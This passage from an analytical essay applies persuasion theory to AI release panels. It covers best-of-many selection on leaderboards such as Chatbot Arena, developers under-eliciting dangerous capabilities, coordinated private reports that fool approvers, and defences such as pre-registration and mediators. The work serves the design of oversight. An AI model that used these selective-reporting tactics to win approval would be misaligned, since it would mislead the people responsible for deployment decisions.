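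Ali and colleagues also find that, up to a point, the proposer and the responder both gain if the responder is informed more often. The proposer doesn't become more honest in that range, but more of his proposals pass. This gives a developer a selfish reason to help its approvers understand the tests.

Requiring the proposer to offer a choice of two policies has mixed effects. If the responder is never informed, she trusts him when he has up to six options instead of three. But if she is informed a quarter of the time and he has eight or more options, the requirement lowers the acceptance rate from about a third to about a quarter. This happens because he can offer a moderate policy for an informed responder alongside a greedy one in case she is uninformed, so an uninformed responder refuses both.

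The model has one responder, who knows how many options there were. If approvers don't realise there was a choice, the proposer has no reason to hold back.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI leaderboards offer some evidence of how developers behave when they can choose among true results. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, which let them identify models that companies were testing under anonymous names.

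They counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta. Arena didn't require companies to publish these scores, so a company could test many variants and publish only the best.

Singh and colleagues then tried this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulations suggested bigger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about the size, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

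Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

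The last point is correct, but this kind of selection works because of margins of error. The copies' scores were accurate to within about 21 points either way. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high by luck alone. More votes per variant would shrink the effect, which may explain Arena's lower figure.

Arena is also right that fresh votes remove luck, but they don't remove a real difference between the variant on the leaderboard and the model people get. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.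 If so, no single model had earned all the scores, and Meta was doing what an evaluator does when it gives each approver a different passing result.

The rules have since become stricter. In May 2025, LMArena (2025), since renamed Arena, began marking a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. The label stayed until 2,000 new votes had come in. By April 2026, Arena applied a similar label to any model tested before its release (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A company that offers early access to a model on Arena must also confirm in writing that the model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ.

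Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and get the results privately. Arena also has more to lose by upsetting developers than it did as an academic project. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

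Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that variants of one model make similar mistakes, so testing 27 of them gives a company fewer than 27 independent tries. In their scenarios, the equivalent number was between 5 and 19. They also checked 394 claims that one model was better than the next on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. For 391 of these, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even without hidden selection.

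There is also some evidence against widespread gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately on benchmarks for which leading laboratories publish scores and on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant difference. The test was coarse, because a single score published by any leading laboratory was enough to put a benchmark in the first group.

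All this evidence concerns tests of general ability, where a developer wants a high score. On tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer may want a low score, and it can get one by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological risks, found that many gave only basic information about how testers had tried to bring out those abilities. Readers often couldn't tell whether a different approach would have produced a more worrying result.

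### Registering tests in advance

The natural remedy is for the evaluator to register its protocol, including the system version, before testing and then disclose every run. Approvers then know which results exist, so they can treat a missing one as bad news, and unravelling works again. With the 5% test and ten registered runs, they could insist on ten passes, which an unsafe system would almost never achieve.

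Registration does not make the evaluator choose a good test. In the running example, the evaluator could register a single run of a test that passes 3/7 of unsafe systems, which is slightly worse than showing the best of ten runs of the 5% test. But the approvers would know how weak the test was, so they would no longer be 95% confident when they should be 71% confident. This matters most for approvers who would otherwise take a pass at face value. Registration alone might change very little for approvers who already suspected ten runs and allowed for them.

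An evaluator can also experiment before it registers a test. Suppose it has ten tests, each of which wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems, independently of the others, and a system that passes a test once will always pass it. The evaluator tries all ten in private, registers one that the system passed, and runs it again. The registered run follows the rules, but an unsafe system has a 40% chance of being passed this way. If passing were a matter of luck, the registered run would be a fresh draw with a false-pass rate of 5%. Registration therefore removes lucky results, as fresh votes do on Arena, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing a test it already knows the system will pass.

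Drug regulators face a version of this problem, because companies design their registered trials already knowing a good deal from earlier research. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, shows that this private knowledge doesn't always hurt the regulator. If bad results cost the company more than good ones, for instance because it has to treat patients who don't recover, a company with promising early research will run a more informative trial to set itself apart from less confident companies. Forcing it to publish the early research would remove that incentive, and the regulator would learn less. If good results cost more, companies with different private knowledge may all choose the same trial, and the regulator can be worse off than if the companies had no private knowledge.

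An AI developer might belong to either group. Bad news can do it real harm, since a failed safety test can mean months of retraining. But Jiang assumes that the sender has only a rough idea of the truth from early research and can't predict which way the trial's errors will fall. A developer that has already run the registered test in private knows much more.

To prevent this, the evaluator would have to register its tests before it had access to the finished system, or someone else would have to pick the tests from a longer registered list. Both are awkward when testers need to adapt to what they find. The review of chemical and biological reports makes a more modest recommendation, that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. Testers could still explore, but the developer could no longer wait until it saw the results to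 decide what counts as a warning.

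## Approvers who compare reports or run their own tests

The 75% scheme breaks down once approvers compare their reports, because any conflict between them proves that the system is unsafe.

### What talking achieves

Suppose A and B compare reports before voting, while C talks to nobody. If their reports conflict, A and B both reject, and C's vote alone isn't enough to deploy. An unsafe system is deployed only when A and B are the two who heard "pass", which happens for an unsafe system with probability 3/14, so the overall probability of deployment falls from 75% to 45%. If all three compare reports, they notice every conflict and deploy only the 30% of systems that are safe.

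An evaluator that expects this will change its scheme. If all three approvers share everything, its reports are in effect public, so it uses the best public test and gets 60%. It has to do the same even if only A and B talk. *Persuading communicating voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2021) proves this for a two-of-three vote. A and B have the same information, so they always vote the same way. The evaluator has to convince both of them, and then it doesn't need C.

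| Who compares reports | Evaluator doesn't expect it | Evaluator expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | 75% |
| A and B | 45% | 60% |
| A, B and C | 30% | 60% |

Sharing reports therefore removes the advantage the evaluator gained from keeping them private, but the evaluator still benefits from choosing the test. With sharing, the panel is right 70% of the time instead of 55%.

Leaving the evaluator unsure whether the approvers will compare reports helps them only if the evaluator misjudges how likely they are to do so. If all three compare reports with probability q, the private scheme leads to deployment with probability 75% − 45% × q. The evaluator prefers it to the public test, which leads to deployment with probability 60%, as long as q is below one third. By choosing the better scheme for a given q, the evaluator gets deployment at least 60% of the time. Since both schemes deploy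 every safe system, the panel is then right at most 70% of the time.

Comparing reports helps approvers more when the evaluator hasn't committed to a test. When approvers compare what the evaluator told them privately, its cheap talk becomes a public statement. At a prior of 45%, this reduces deployment from 100% to zero.

### Leaks

Real approvers may share some reports and not others. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies a sender whose private messages may leak. It calls a scheme robust to m leaks if everyone who receives the message "accept" would still accept after seeing any m of the other messages. It defines the price of robustness as the sender's best payoff with fully private messages divided by its best payoff with a robust scheme.

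A single leaked "fail" defeats the 75% scheme. To fix this, the evaluator must sometimes say "fail" about safe systems too. In one of the paper's constructions, when the system is safe, the evaluator tosses a coin for each approver and says "pass" only on heads. A leaked "fail" then no longer proves the system is unsafe, but a "pass" is weaker evidence that it is safe, and the evaluator has to cut its false passes by a factor of 2^(m+1).

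The maximum price depends on what the sender wants. If each extra acceptance is worth more than the last, as when the sender needs everyone to accept, the price can double with every leak until it is roughly proportional to the number of receivers. If each extra acceptance is worth less than the last, the price grows only in proportion to m. These growth rates apply to large groups. In the running example, the price can't exceed 75/60, or 1.25, because the public test is always available. A short calculation from the definition shows that the price reaches 1.25 when guarding against just one leak.

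But an evaluator can tolerate some leaks, even if they sometimes lose it an approval. Suppose one approver, picked at random, shows their report to one random colleague. This hurts the private scheme, which otherwise gets the system deployed with probability 75%, only if the approver who shares is the one who heard "fail", a one-in-three chance. With this leak, unsafe systems get through with probability 2/3 × 9/14 = 3/7, and the overall probability of deployment is 60%, the same as with the public test. If such a leak happens only half the time, the private scheme gets 67.5%, so the evaluator still does better with it than with the public test.

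Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for larger groups. When the sender gains more from each extra acceptance than from the one before, and the leaked messages all reach one random receiver, the price stays below a fixed number no matter how many messages leak.

### More conversation can help the evaluator

*Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) shows that more sharing does not always make manipulation harder. In its example, a company needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. Each client sees their own report and those of the people they talk to, and the company knows who talks to whom. The paper uses a prior of one third, and the last column converts the results to the 30% of the running example.

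| Who compares reports | Conversations | Success, prior 1/3 | Success, prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 93.3% | 84% |
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 88.9% | 80% |
| Each client with two neighbours in a circle | 9 | 93.3% | 84% |
| Everyone with everyone | 36 | 66.7% | 60% |

Pairs hurt the company because the members of a pair always act together, so it can't always stop at exactly five clients and sometimes has to use a false pass on a sixth. In the circle, each client sees a different set of three reports. If the product is bad, the company can tell two neighbouring clients "fail". Those two and the client on either side of them see a "fail" and refuse. The other five see only passes and adopt, so the company again convinces exactly as many clients as it needs.

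One extra conversation between voters can be enough to let the sender guarantee approval. Kerman and Tenev give an example with four voters, two of whom must accept, and a prior probability of one third that the proposal is good. The sender can't guarantee approval if B compares reports with A and C while D talks to nobody, but it can if D also compares reports with C. When the proposal is bad, the sender tells either A or D "fail" and tells the other three "pass". If it picks A, then A and B see the "fail", but C and D see only passes and accept.

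Conversation among approvers never gives the evaluator a higher chance of approval than it would have if nobody talked, or a lower one than under a public test. With a 30% prior, any conversation the evaluator foresees lowers that chance to 60% on a panel of three with a quota of two. On larger panels, the effect depends on who talks to whom. If a chair exchanges reports with each member separately, the evaluator in Kerman and Tenev's model does as well as if the chair had left the panel and the quota had stayed the same. For a three-of-five rule and the same prior, this lowers the chance of approval from 80% to 70%, while a meeting of all five would lower it to 60%.

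### Copying colleagues in

A company might instead require the evaluator to copy every memo to a second approver, so no memo is private. Suppose the evaluator sends one memo to A and B, one to A and C, and one to B and C. Each approver then reads two of the three memos.

This doesn't stop the 75% scheme. Babichenko and colleagues prove that a sender can do everything it could do with private messages as long as no receiver sees all the channels that another receiver sees. The proof uses an idea from cryptography. To tell A something privately, the evaluator tosses a coin and reports how it landed in the memo to A and B. In the memo to A and C it writes, say, "A's result is a pass if the coin came up heads and a fail if tails". B knows only the coin toss and C knows only the rule, so neither learns anything about A's result. The evaluator can send private messages to B and C in the same way.

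Approvers would be suspicious of a memo about a coin. But an ordinary memo could say that the system met the criterion set out in an annex, when only some of the memo's readers have received that annex.

Sending one approver every memo works much better. Suppose A sees all the memos, while B and C see only their own. A would notice any conflict and reject, so the only pair the evaluator could still fool is B and C. Each of them tolerates false passes for at most 3/7 of unsafe systems, so the evaluator can't get more than 60% of systems approved. This protects the company as well as a full meeting would, even if B and C never speak.

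### Would approvers tell each other the truth?

Approvers with the same threshold want the same decision once they know the same facts, so they have no reason to mislead one another. The 75% scheme would also fail if their thresholds differed, since none of them wants to deploy a system that is certainly unsafe.

An approver may have reason to withhold weaker evidence. Suppose deployment requires two votes from the product lead, chief scientist and head of safety, who need 40%, 60% and 90% confidence that the system is safe. Everyone is 65% confident, and the product lead then gets a private report that is half as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Sharing it would lower everyone's confidence to 48%, and the chief scientist would no longer vote to deploy. The product lead would still want deployment, so the product lead keeps quiet. The head of safety could similarly withhold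 a favourable report. If everyone were 48% confident and the report would raise this to 65%, sharing it would get the system deployed against the head of safety's wishes.

An evaluator could exploit this by making its bad news mild enough that the lenient approvers would withhold it from the others. If everyone knows that each approver received a written report, colleagues can ask to see it and treat a refusal as bad news. An oral briefing is easier to misreport. Requiring the evaluator to send everything to every approver avoids the problem, because the approvers then don't have to rely on one another's honesty.

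Rivals have another reason to keep information to themselves. In Chen and Qi (2024), *Optimality of Public Persuasion in Job Seeking*, an adviser recommends a student to several employers, who may talk to each other afterwards. An employer who learns that the student is excellent may hide this from competitors. Chen and Qi prove that sending every employer the same public letter is optimal for the adviser, however the employers communicate.

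In the running example, by contrast, private reports get every system deployed if one acceptance is enough. This is because a safe system benefits all three approvers, and each counts that benefit when deciding how many false passes to tolerate. Only one employer can hire a good student, so the adviser can't count the same success several times.

### When approvers can run their own tests

So far the approvers have had to rely on what others told them. Now suppose a single approver, with the usual 30% prior and 50% threshold, can run a perfect test after seeing the evaluator's public report. The test costs 0.1, a safe deployment gains 1, and an unsafe one loses 1.

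An approver who is inclined to accept will run the test if the chance that the system is unsafe is more than 10%. If the evaluator raises this approver's confidence that the system is safe to only 50%, the approver will run the test and deploy only the safe systems. The evaluator does better by raising that confidence to 90%, where the test is no longer worth running. This requires cutting the evaluator's false-pass rate from 3/7 to 1/21.

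| Cost of the approver's test | Confidence needed to skip it | Probability of deployment | Unsafe deployments, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 30.3% | 0.3% |

The approver never actually runs the test. Being able to run it cheaply is enough to get a much better report from the evaluator.

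Akkar's committee theorem covers a much more general case, in which members may have different thresholds and costs and can choose how informative a private test to buy. The most demanding member is the one who needs the highest confidence to accept without further testing. At that level of confidence, every other member would also accept without testing under any voting rule, provided they expect their colleagues to do the same. So whatever the rule, the evaluator can use the test it would have designed for the most demanding member and win approval at least as often. That test already passes every safe system, so any extra approvals under another rule are of unsafe systems.

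Adding approvers can make unsafe deployments more common. Suppose a company replaces the single approver in the example with three identical ones, two of whom must accept, and each can buy the test for 0.1. The evaluator goes back to its weak public test, which leaves everyone 50% confident that the system is safe after a pass. An approver who expects both colleagues to accept can't change the outcome, so they have no reason to buy the test. Nobody buys it, and unsafe deployments rise from 3.3% of all cases to 30%. If all three approvers must accept, each can still block the system, so the test remains worth buying. But each may leave a colleague to buy it, and sometimes nobody will.

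An approver who can run tests may demand more confidence than one who has a higher threshold but can't test. In the example, a head of safety who can't test anything accepts at 90% confidence. A product lead with a threshold of only 40%, but with a test that costs 0.05, would require 95%. A company may therefore gain more from giving one approver a budget and access to the system than from appointing a stricter one.

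The theorem assumes that the evaluator can produce any test for free. Akkar gives a counterexample in which the evaluator has only two tests and the prior probability that the system is safe is 50%. If a member with an 80% threshold decides, the evaluator uses a test that passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If a member with a 60% threshold decides, it uses one that passes every safe system and two thirds of the unsafe ones. The stricter member blocks more unsafe systems but also some safe ones, so neither is clearly the better choice. The theorem also assumes that the members settle on the pattern of voting and testing that suits the evaluator best, but members who expect their colleagues to keep investigating may do so too.

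The model also leaves out members who are careless or bribed, and protecting against them was one of the main reasons for requiring several signatures. Giving the best-equipped approver a veto on top of the quota would keep that protection. As long as the others were going to accept, this approver's vote and threat to run a test would still decide the outcome.

### What agreement can't show

Approvers who run their own tests may still make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same benchmarks or similar AI reviewers. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that this can't be detected from the pattern of the approvers' verdicts.

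In their model, the reviewers' verdicts depend on the truth only through something the reviewers share, such as the same documents or the same way of representing them. Let η be the probability that the system is safe, given what the shared material shows. No rule for combining the verdicts can have an error rate below the smaller of η and 1 − η, averaged over everything the material might show. If a shared report is right seven times in eight, this limits accuracy to 87.5%, the same ceiling as in Dietrich and List's jury model. The verdicts would look exactly the same if the report were right only one time in eight. Reviewers who agree 97% of the time could therefore be nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and no one can tell which by counting their agreements.

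Kohli could measure how much the errors of nine AI judges overlapped only because the correct answers were known. A release panel doesn't have the correct answers, so it has to check some cases independently, and the choice of cases matters.

Chang and Zhang give an example in which three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers and pass 200 to human experts, who accept 120. The experts learn that 60% of the reviewers' choices were good, but they learn almost nothing about how many good papers the reviewers missed. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 papers could be acceptable, so the reviewers could have found anything from 13% to 100% of the good papers. Similarly, if AI reviewers search transcripts of a model's behaviour for dangerous incidents and humans look only at what they flag, the humans can't tell how many incidents the reviewers missed.

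Knowing which reviewers found each paper narrows the range a little. Of the 120 papers found, each reviewer found 30 that the other two missed, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found 12. So little overlap suggests that many more remain. If reviewers tend to find the same papers, they have missed at least 150 good ones and found at most 44% of the total. This assumption could fail if each reviewer specialises in a different kind of paper.

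Checking a random sample of the rejected papers is the only way to estimate how many good ones were missed without making assumptions about the reviewers. A sample of 192 of the 800 would give an estimate within 50 of the true number, with 95% confidence, and the same sample size would be enough for thirty reviewers instead of three. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would find at most 30 more good papers. If the overlap estimate is right, the random check would find at least 36 on average, and it would also show roughly how many were left.

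## Several evaluators, and approvers who start from different beliefs

So far, a single evaluator has controlled what the approvers hear, apart from any tests they run themselves. Now suppose a second evaluator can test the same system and publish the results.

### Evaluators with opposite aims

In the running example, the best public test passes 30 safe and 30 unsafe systems out of every 100, which is just enough to persuade the approvers.

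A rival evaluator who wants every system rejected can ruin this without exposing any unsafe systems, by proving that just one of the 30 safe systems is safe. Of the other 59 systems that passed, 29 are safe and 30 are unsafe, so the approvers are only 49% confident that any one of them is safe and reject them all. The share of systems deployed falls from 60% to 1%. The first evaluator does best by revealing everything. If it instead used a stricter test that passed only 20 unsafe systems, the rival would prove that 11 of the safe ones are safe, and the approvers would reject the remaining 39.

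Gentzkow and Kamenica prove the general result in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016). A sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away, so in equilibrium no sender would gain by revealing more. An evaluator who wants approval would not gain when the approvers' belief that the system is safe is 0%, or 50% or higher. One who wants rejection would not gain when that belief is below 50%, or exactly 100%. Both conditions hold only at 0% and 100%, so the approvers learn the truth and deploy the 30% of systems that are safe. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that senders with directly opposed interests typically reveal the truth in every equilibrium.

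In a laboratory experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two senders together revealed more information than one sender did, and the receiver earned more, but the two senders did not disclose everything.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that testing is free and that each evaluator can design its test around the other's. A rival who can run only standard benchmarks might not pick out the right systems. Costs matter too. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies senders who must pay to disclose verifiable information. Under some conditions, each sender discloses less when the others disclose more, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off.

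### Evaluators who both want approval

If both evaluators want approval, the same beliefs satisfy both, and the 60% test survives. One evaluator runs it and the other adds nothing.

Full disclosure is an equilibrium too. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that if every sender reveals the truth, none of them can change what the receiver learns by acting alone. The paper also shows that other equilibria can exist. Two evaluators who want approval would both prefer the one that gets 60% of systems deployed. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove only that more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative, and it can leave the set unchanged.

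A second evaluator can also make matters worse if approvers overestimate how much evidence it adds. Suppose each of two evaluators runs a test that passes 3/7 of unsafe systems. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes both only 18% of the time, and two passes should leave an approver 70% confident that the system is safe. If the second evaluator has copied the first one's test, the second pass adds no evidence, and the approver should be only 50% confident. An approver with a threshold of 60% would reject after one pass but might accept after two if they didn't realize the tests were the same.

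### When the developer chooses the evaluator

Competition between evaluators works differently when the developer decides which of them to hire. Suppose three firms offer tests that pass every safe system, and the approvers know how often each test passes unsafe ones:

| Firm's false-pass rate | Approvers' confidence after a pass | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 37% |
| 40% | 52% | 58% |
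| 60% | 42% | 0% |

The developer hires the second firm, because the third is too lenient for its pass to persuade anyone and the first is stricter than it needs to be. Firms that want the developer's business would move towards 3/7, the rate a single self-interested evaluator would have picked.

If the approvers did the hiring, they would choose the first firm, and the others would have to become stricter to win work. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) studies a receiver who chooses which of several senders to hear. Adding senders makes each one reveal more, and if the senders are unsure of one another's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information.

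Credit ratings show what can happen when the party under review chooses its evaluators. A bond's issuer usually selects and pays the agencies that rate it, and before the 2008 financial crisis it could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and publish only the ones it liked. This resembles the "best of ten runs" problem, except that the issuer selects among agencies instead of runs. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found that agencies were more likely to downgrade complex securities that had only one rating, as one would expect if some issuers had hidden a worse opinion.

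A second rating was not a reliable safeguard, though. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang studied securities backed by bundles of debt. Among top-rated securities, those rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with only one rating. An agency tended to raise its rating above what its own model implied when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A panel worried about shopping can ask the developer to list every evaluator it approached, but the list would not reveal whether an evaluator had relaxed its standards to get hired.

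### Checking evaluators against one another

Without commitment, a single evaluator who always wants approval can't persuade anyone at a prior of 30%. Two such evaluators can, if both know whether the system is safe and each reports separately to a mediator. The mediator recommends deployment if both say "safe" and rejection otherwise. When the system is unsafe and one evaluator says so, the other gains nothing by lying, because the mediator recommends rejection whenever the reports differ. So both can tell the truth, and the panel deploys only safe systems.

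*Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) works out everything a mediator can achieve with two informed senders. The result also covers rules that favour the evaluators, so it matters a great deal who writes the mediator's rule. Suppose the mediator recommends deployment in 3/7 of the cases where both evaluators say "unsafe", and still recommends rejection after any mismatch. An unsafe system is then deployed 3/7 of the time if both evaluators tell the truth, but never if only one of them lies. An approver who hears "deploy" is 50% confident that the system is safe, and accepts. The panel deploys 60% of systems, exactly what one evaluator could get by committing to a public test.

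Opposed evaluators revealed everything when they could run tests, but they are useless here. If one always wants deployment and the other never does, the theorem implies that the mediator must recommend deployment equally often for safe and unsafe systems. When the evaluators' reports conflict, the mediator can't tell who is lying, and any recommendation it makes rewards one of them.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) found that consulting two experts with the same bias never helps, while consulting two with opposite biases always does. This seems to contradict the result above, but their experts speak in turn, and each wants a decision somewhat higher or lower than the ideal one, rather than the same decision whatever the facts. Checking one report against another also requires that neither evaluator knows what the other has said, and it can't detect two evaluators who agree in advance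 to say "safe", because their reports will always match.

With three or more evaluators, the mediator can follow the majority. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Resilient Information Aggregation*, note that no single evaluator can then change the outcome, whatever the evaluators want. The mediator can implement any policy that leaves the receiver at least as well off as having no information. This remains true if some evaluators collude, as long as they are fewer than half of the total.

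If a majority can collude, the mediator's options depend on what the evaluators want. If they all want approval, the paper's conditions allow a stricter rule, under which the mediator recommends deployment only if every evaluator reports "safe". With five evaluators, the majority rule withstands two colluding liars, whatever their aims. The stricter rule withstands four who want approval, but a single evaluator who wants rejection can block every system. Choosing between quotas for approvers involves the same trade-off. Five firms with one owner count as one evaluator, so it also matters who controls them.

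### When each evaluator knows only part of the truth

Approvers can compare evaluators' reports only if the evaluators know the same things. If one evaluator tests hacking and another tests biology, approvers can't use either report to check the other.

Best, Quigley and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Confer*, study this problem with senders who all lean towards acceptance. In their example, two senders each privately see a score of −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely. Accepting is worth the sum of the scores to the receiver and three more than that to each sender, so the senders always want acceptance. If one sender knew both scores, the receiver could learn nothing from them. With two, the receiver can use this rule:

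- If the reported scores add up to less than 0, reject.
- If they add up to exactly 0, accept.
- If they add up to 1 or 2, accept one time in three.

A sender who exaggerates may push the total into the range where acceptance is less likely, and this risk is just enough to keep both senders honest. The receiver gains 4/27 on average, a third of the 4/9 they would gain if they saw the scores themselves.

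As the same information is split among more senders, the best rule becomes simpler. The receiver accepts when the reported total falls in a middle range and rejects when it is low or extremely high. Rejecting extremely high totals deters lying and does little harm, because honest reports rarely produce them. A panel would find such a rule hard to defend, since it would sometimes reject the system with the most impressive reports. Even with this rule, the panel would make worse decisions than if it knew the truth.

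Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, give exact conditions for honesty when two senders compete. Suppose a panel will deploy at most one of two models. Each model has its own evaluator, who knows only whether that model is safe, wants it chosen, and commits in advance to a reporting rule. The panel picks the model it has more confidence in, provided that this is at least 50%. If both are equally good, it picks model A with probability p. Let x be the prior probability that both models are safe, y that only A is safe, and z that only B is safe. Full honesty by both evaluators is an equilibrium if and only if

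px ≥ y and (1 − p)x ≥ z

Blurring its report helps an evaluator when the other model is unsafe, because the panel will then accept a model that is only 50% likely to be safe. It hurts when the other model is safe, because only a fully convincing report can then compete. So honesty is the better strategy when both models are likely to be safe together. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 49% chance that both models are safe and a 15% chance for each that it is the only safe one. An honest evaluator then wins 39.5% of the time. An evaluator that said "safe" whenever its own model was safe, and as often as the panel would tolerate when it wasn't, would lose whenever the other model was safe and win only 30% of the time. If all four combinations of safe and unsafe are equally likely, honesty does worse, winning 37.5% of the time compared with 50% for always saying "safe".

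The panel can restore honesty for any prior by committing to a different decision rule. For example, it could choose A with a probability equal to its belief that only A is safe, plus p times its belief that both are safe, and treat B in the corresponding way. The panel's beliefs average to the prior whatever the reports are, so an evaluator can't raise its average chance of winning by making its reports less precise.

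The same idea would work with one evaluator. If the panel in the running example accepted with a probability equal to its confidence, every test would lead to deployment 30% of the time, and the evaluator would gain nothing from a weak test. But the panel would have to stick to this rule after seeing the report. If the report left it 60% confident, it would have to reject 40% of the time, even though it would rather accept.

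### When the evaluator misjudges the approvers

All of these schemes assume that everyone shares a prior and that the evaluator knows it. This assumption matters because a pass on the best test leaves the approvers only just confident enough to approve. If a public test assumes a prior of 30% but the approvers start from 28%, a pass leaves them 47.6% confident, so they reject every system.

An evaluator who isn't sure of the approvers' prior therefore has to leave a margin. The table shows what this costs when 30% of systems are in fact safe and two of three approvers must accept:

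| Lowest prior the scheme allows for | Highest false-pass rate per approver | Public test | Coordinated private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.9% | 60% | 75% |
| 28% | 38.9% | 57.2% | 70.8% |
| 20% | 25% | 47.5% | 56.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 37.8% | 41.7% |

An evaluator gives up little by adding a small margin. If it thinks the approvers' prior is either 30% or 28%, it should skip the margin on a public test only if it is more than 95% sure that the prior is 30%. Approvers who don't reveal how doubtful they are can therefore expect a slightly better test, but the test improves much only when the range of plausible priors is wide.

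A single sceptical approver reduces the probability of deployment more under private reports than under a public test. If only C starts from 28%, A and B still accept after a public pass, and the probability stays at 60%. Under the private 75% scheme, C rejects everything, and the probability falls to 45%, as it did with one strategic approver.

Misplaced trust has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer's good reputation raises the approvers' prior that a system is safe to 40%, although only 30% of its systems are safe. The best coordinated scheme then gets every system through a two-of-three vote, so the panel is right 30% of the time. Even the public test becomes harmful, because it now passes two thirds of unsafe systems. With it, the panel is right 53% of the time, compared with 70% if it refused every system.

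Approvers can also start from different beliefs. When a system is either safe or unsafe, a different prior has the same effect as a different threshold, because the false-pass rate an approver tolerates is their prior odds of safety divided by their threshold odds. Suppose all three approvers have a threshold of 50%, but the head of safety initially thinks the system is 10% likely to be safe, the chief scientist 30% and the product lead 60%. The product lead will approve without any evidence, so the evaluator needs only one more vote. A public test aimed at the chief scientist gets 43% of unsafe systems through. Private reports get 54% through, because the evaluator can sometimes win the head of safety's vote instead.

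### When the evaluator and the approvers disagree

An evaluator who is sincerely more optimistic than the panel has less reason to manipulate it. Suppose the evaluator is 80% confident that the system is safe, while the approvers are 30% confident. The best public test stays the same, since it depends on what the approvers believe. But the evaluator now expects approval 89% of the time with that test and 80% of the time with full disclosure. It therefore expects to gain 9 percentage points by blurring the result, compared with 30 for an evaluator who shares the approvers' prior.

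Kartik and colleagues prove a related theorem. Roughly, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own view. Here, the evaluator expects the approvers to be, on average, 44% confident after the weak test and 80% confident after full disclosure.

Disagreement can also create opportunities for manipulation. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, show that it gives more senders a reason to try to move the receiver's beliefs, though it gives them no new ways to do so. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose value is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the value they expect the project to have. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%.

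The bureaucrat expects 1.7, far more than the politician's 1.1, so a full investigation would probably disappoint the bureaucrat. The politician instead orders a study that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5, and if not, it rises to 1.83, because the bureaucrat thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. The politician is 90% sure of the second result and so expects effort of 1.8. If they had shared a prior, no study could have raised the average effort.

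Alonso and Câmara prove that such a study exists for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three possible states and the receiver chooses an action equal to the value they expect. A panel that decides how widely to release a system, not just whether to release it, could be vulnerable to such a study. An evaluator who privately doubted the system could pick a question whose likely answer the enthusiasts would misread.

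### Preparing for the worst

An evaluator may know little about what the approvers believe. *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs* (Kosterina, 2017) models a sender who knows only that the receiver assigns at least a certain probability to the state being good. The sender plans for the worst prior that meets this condition. In the paper's example, the sender is a drug company and the receiver is the FDA.

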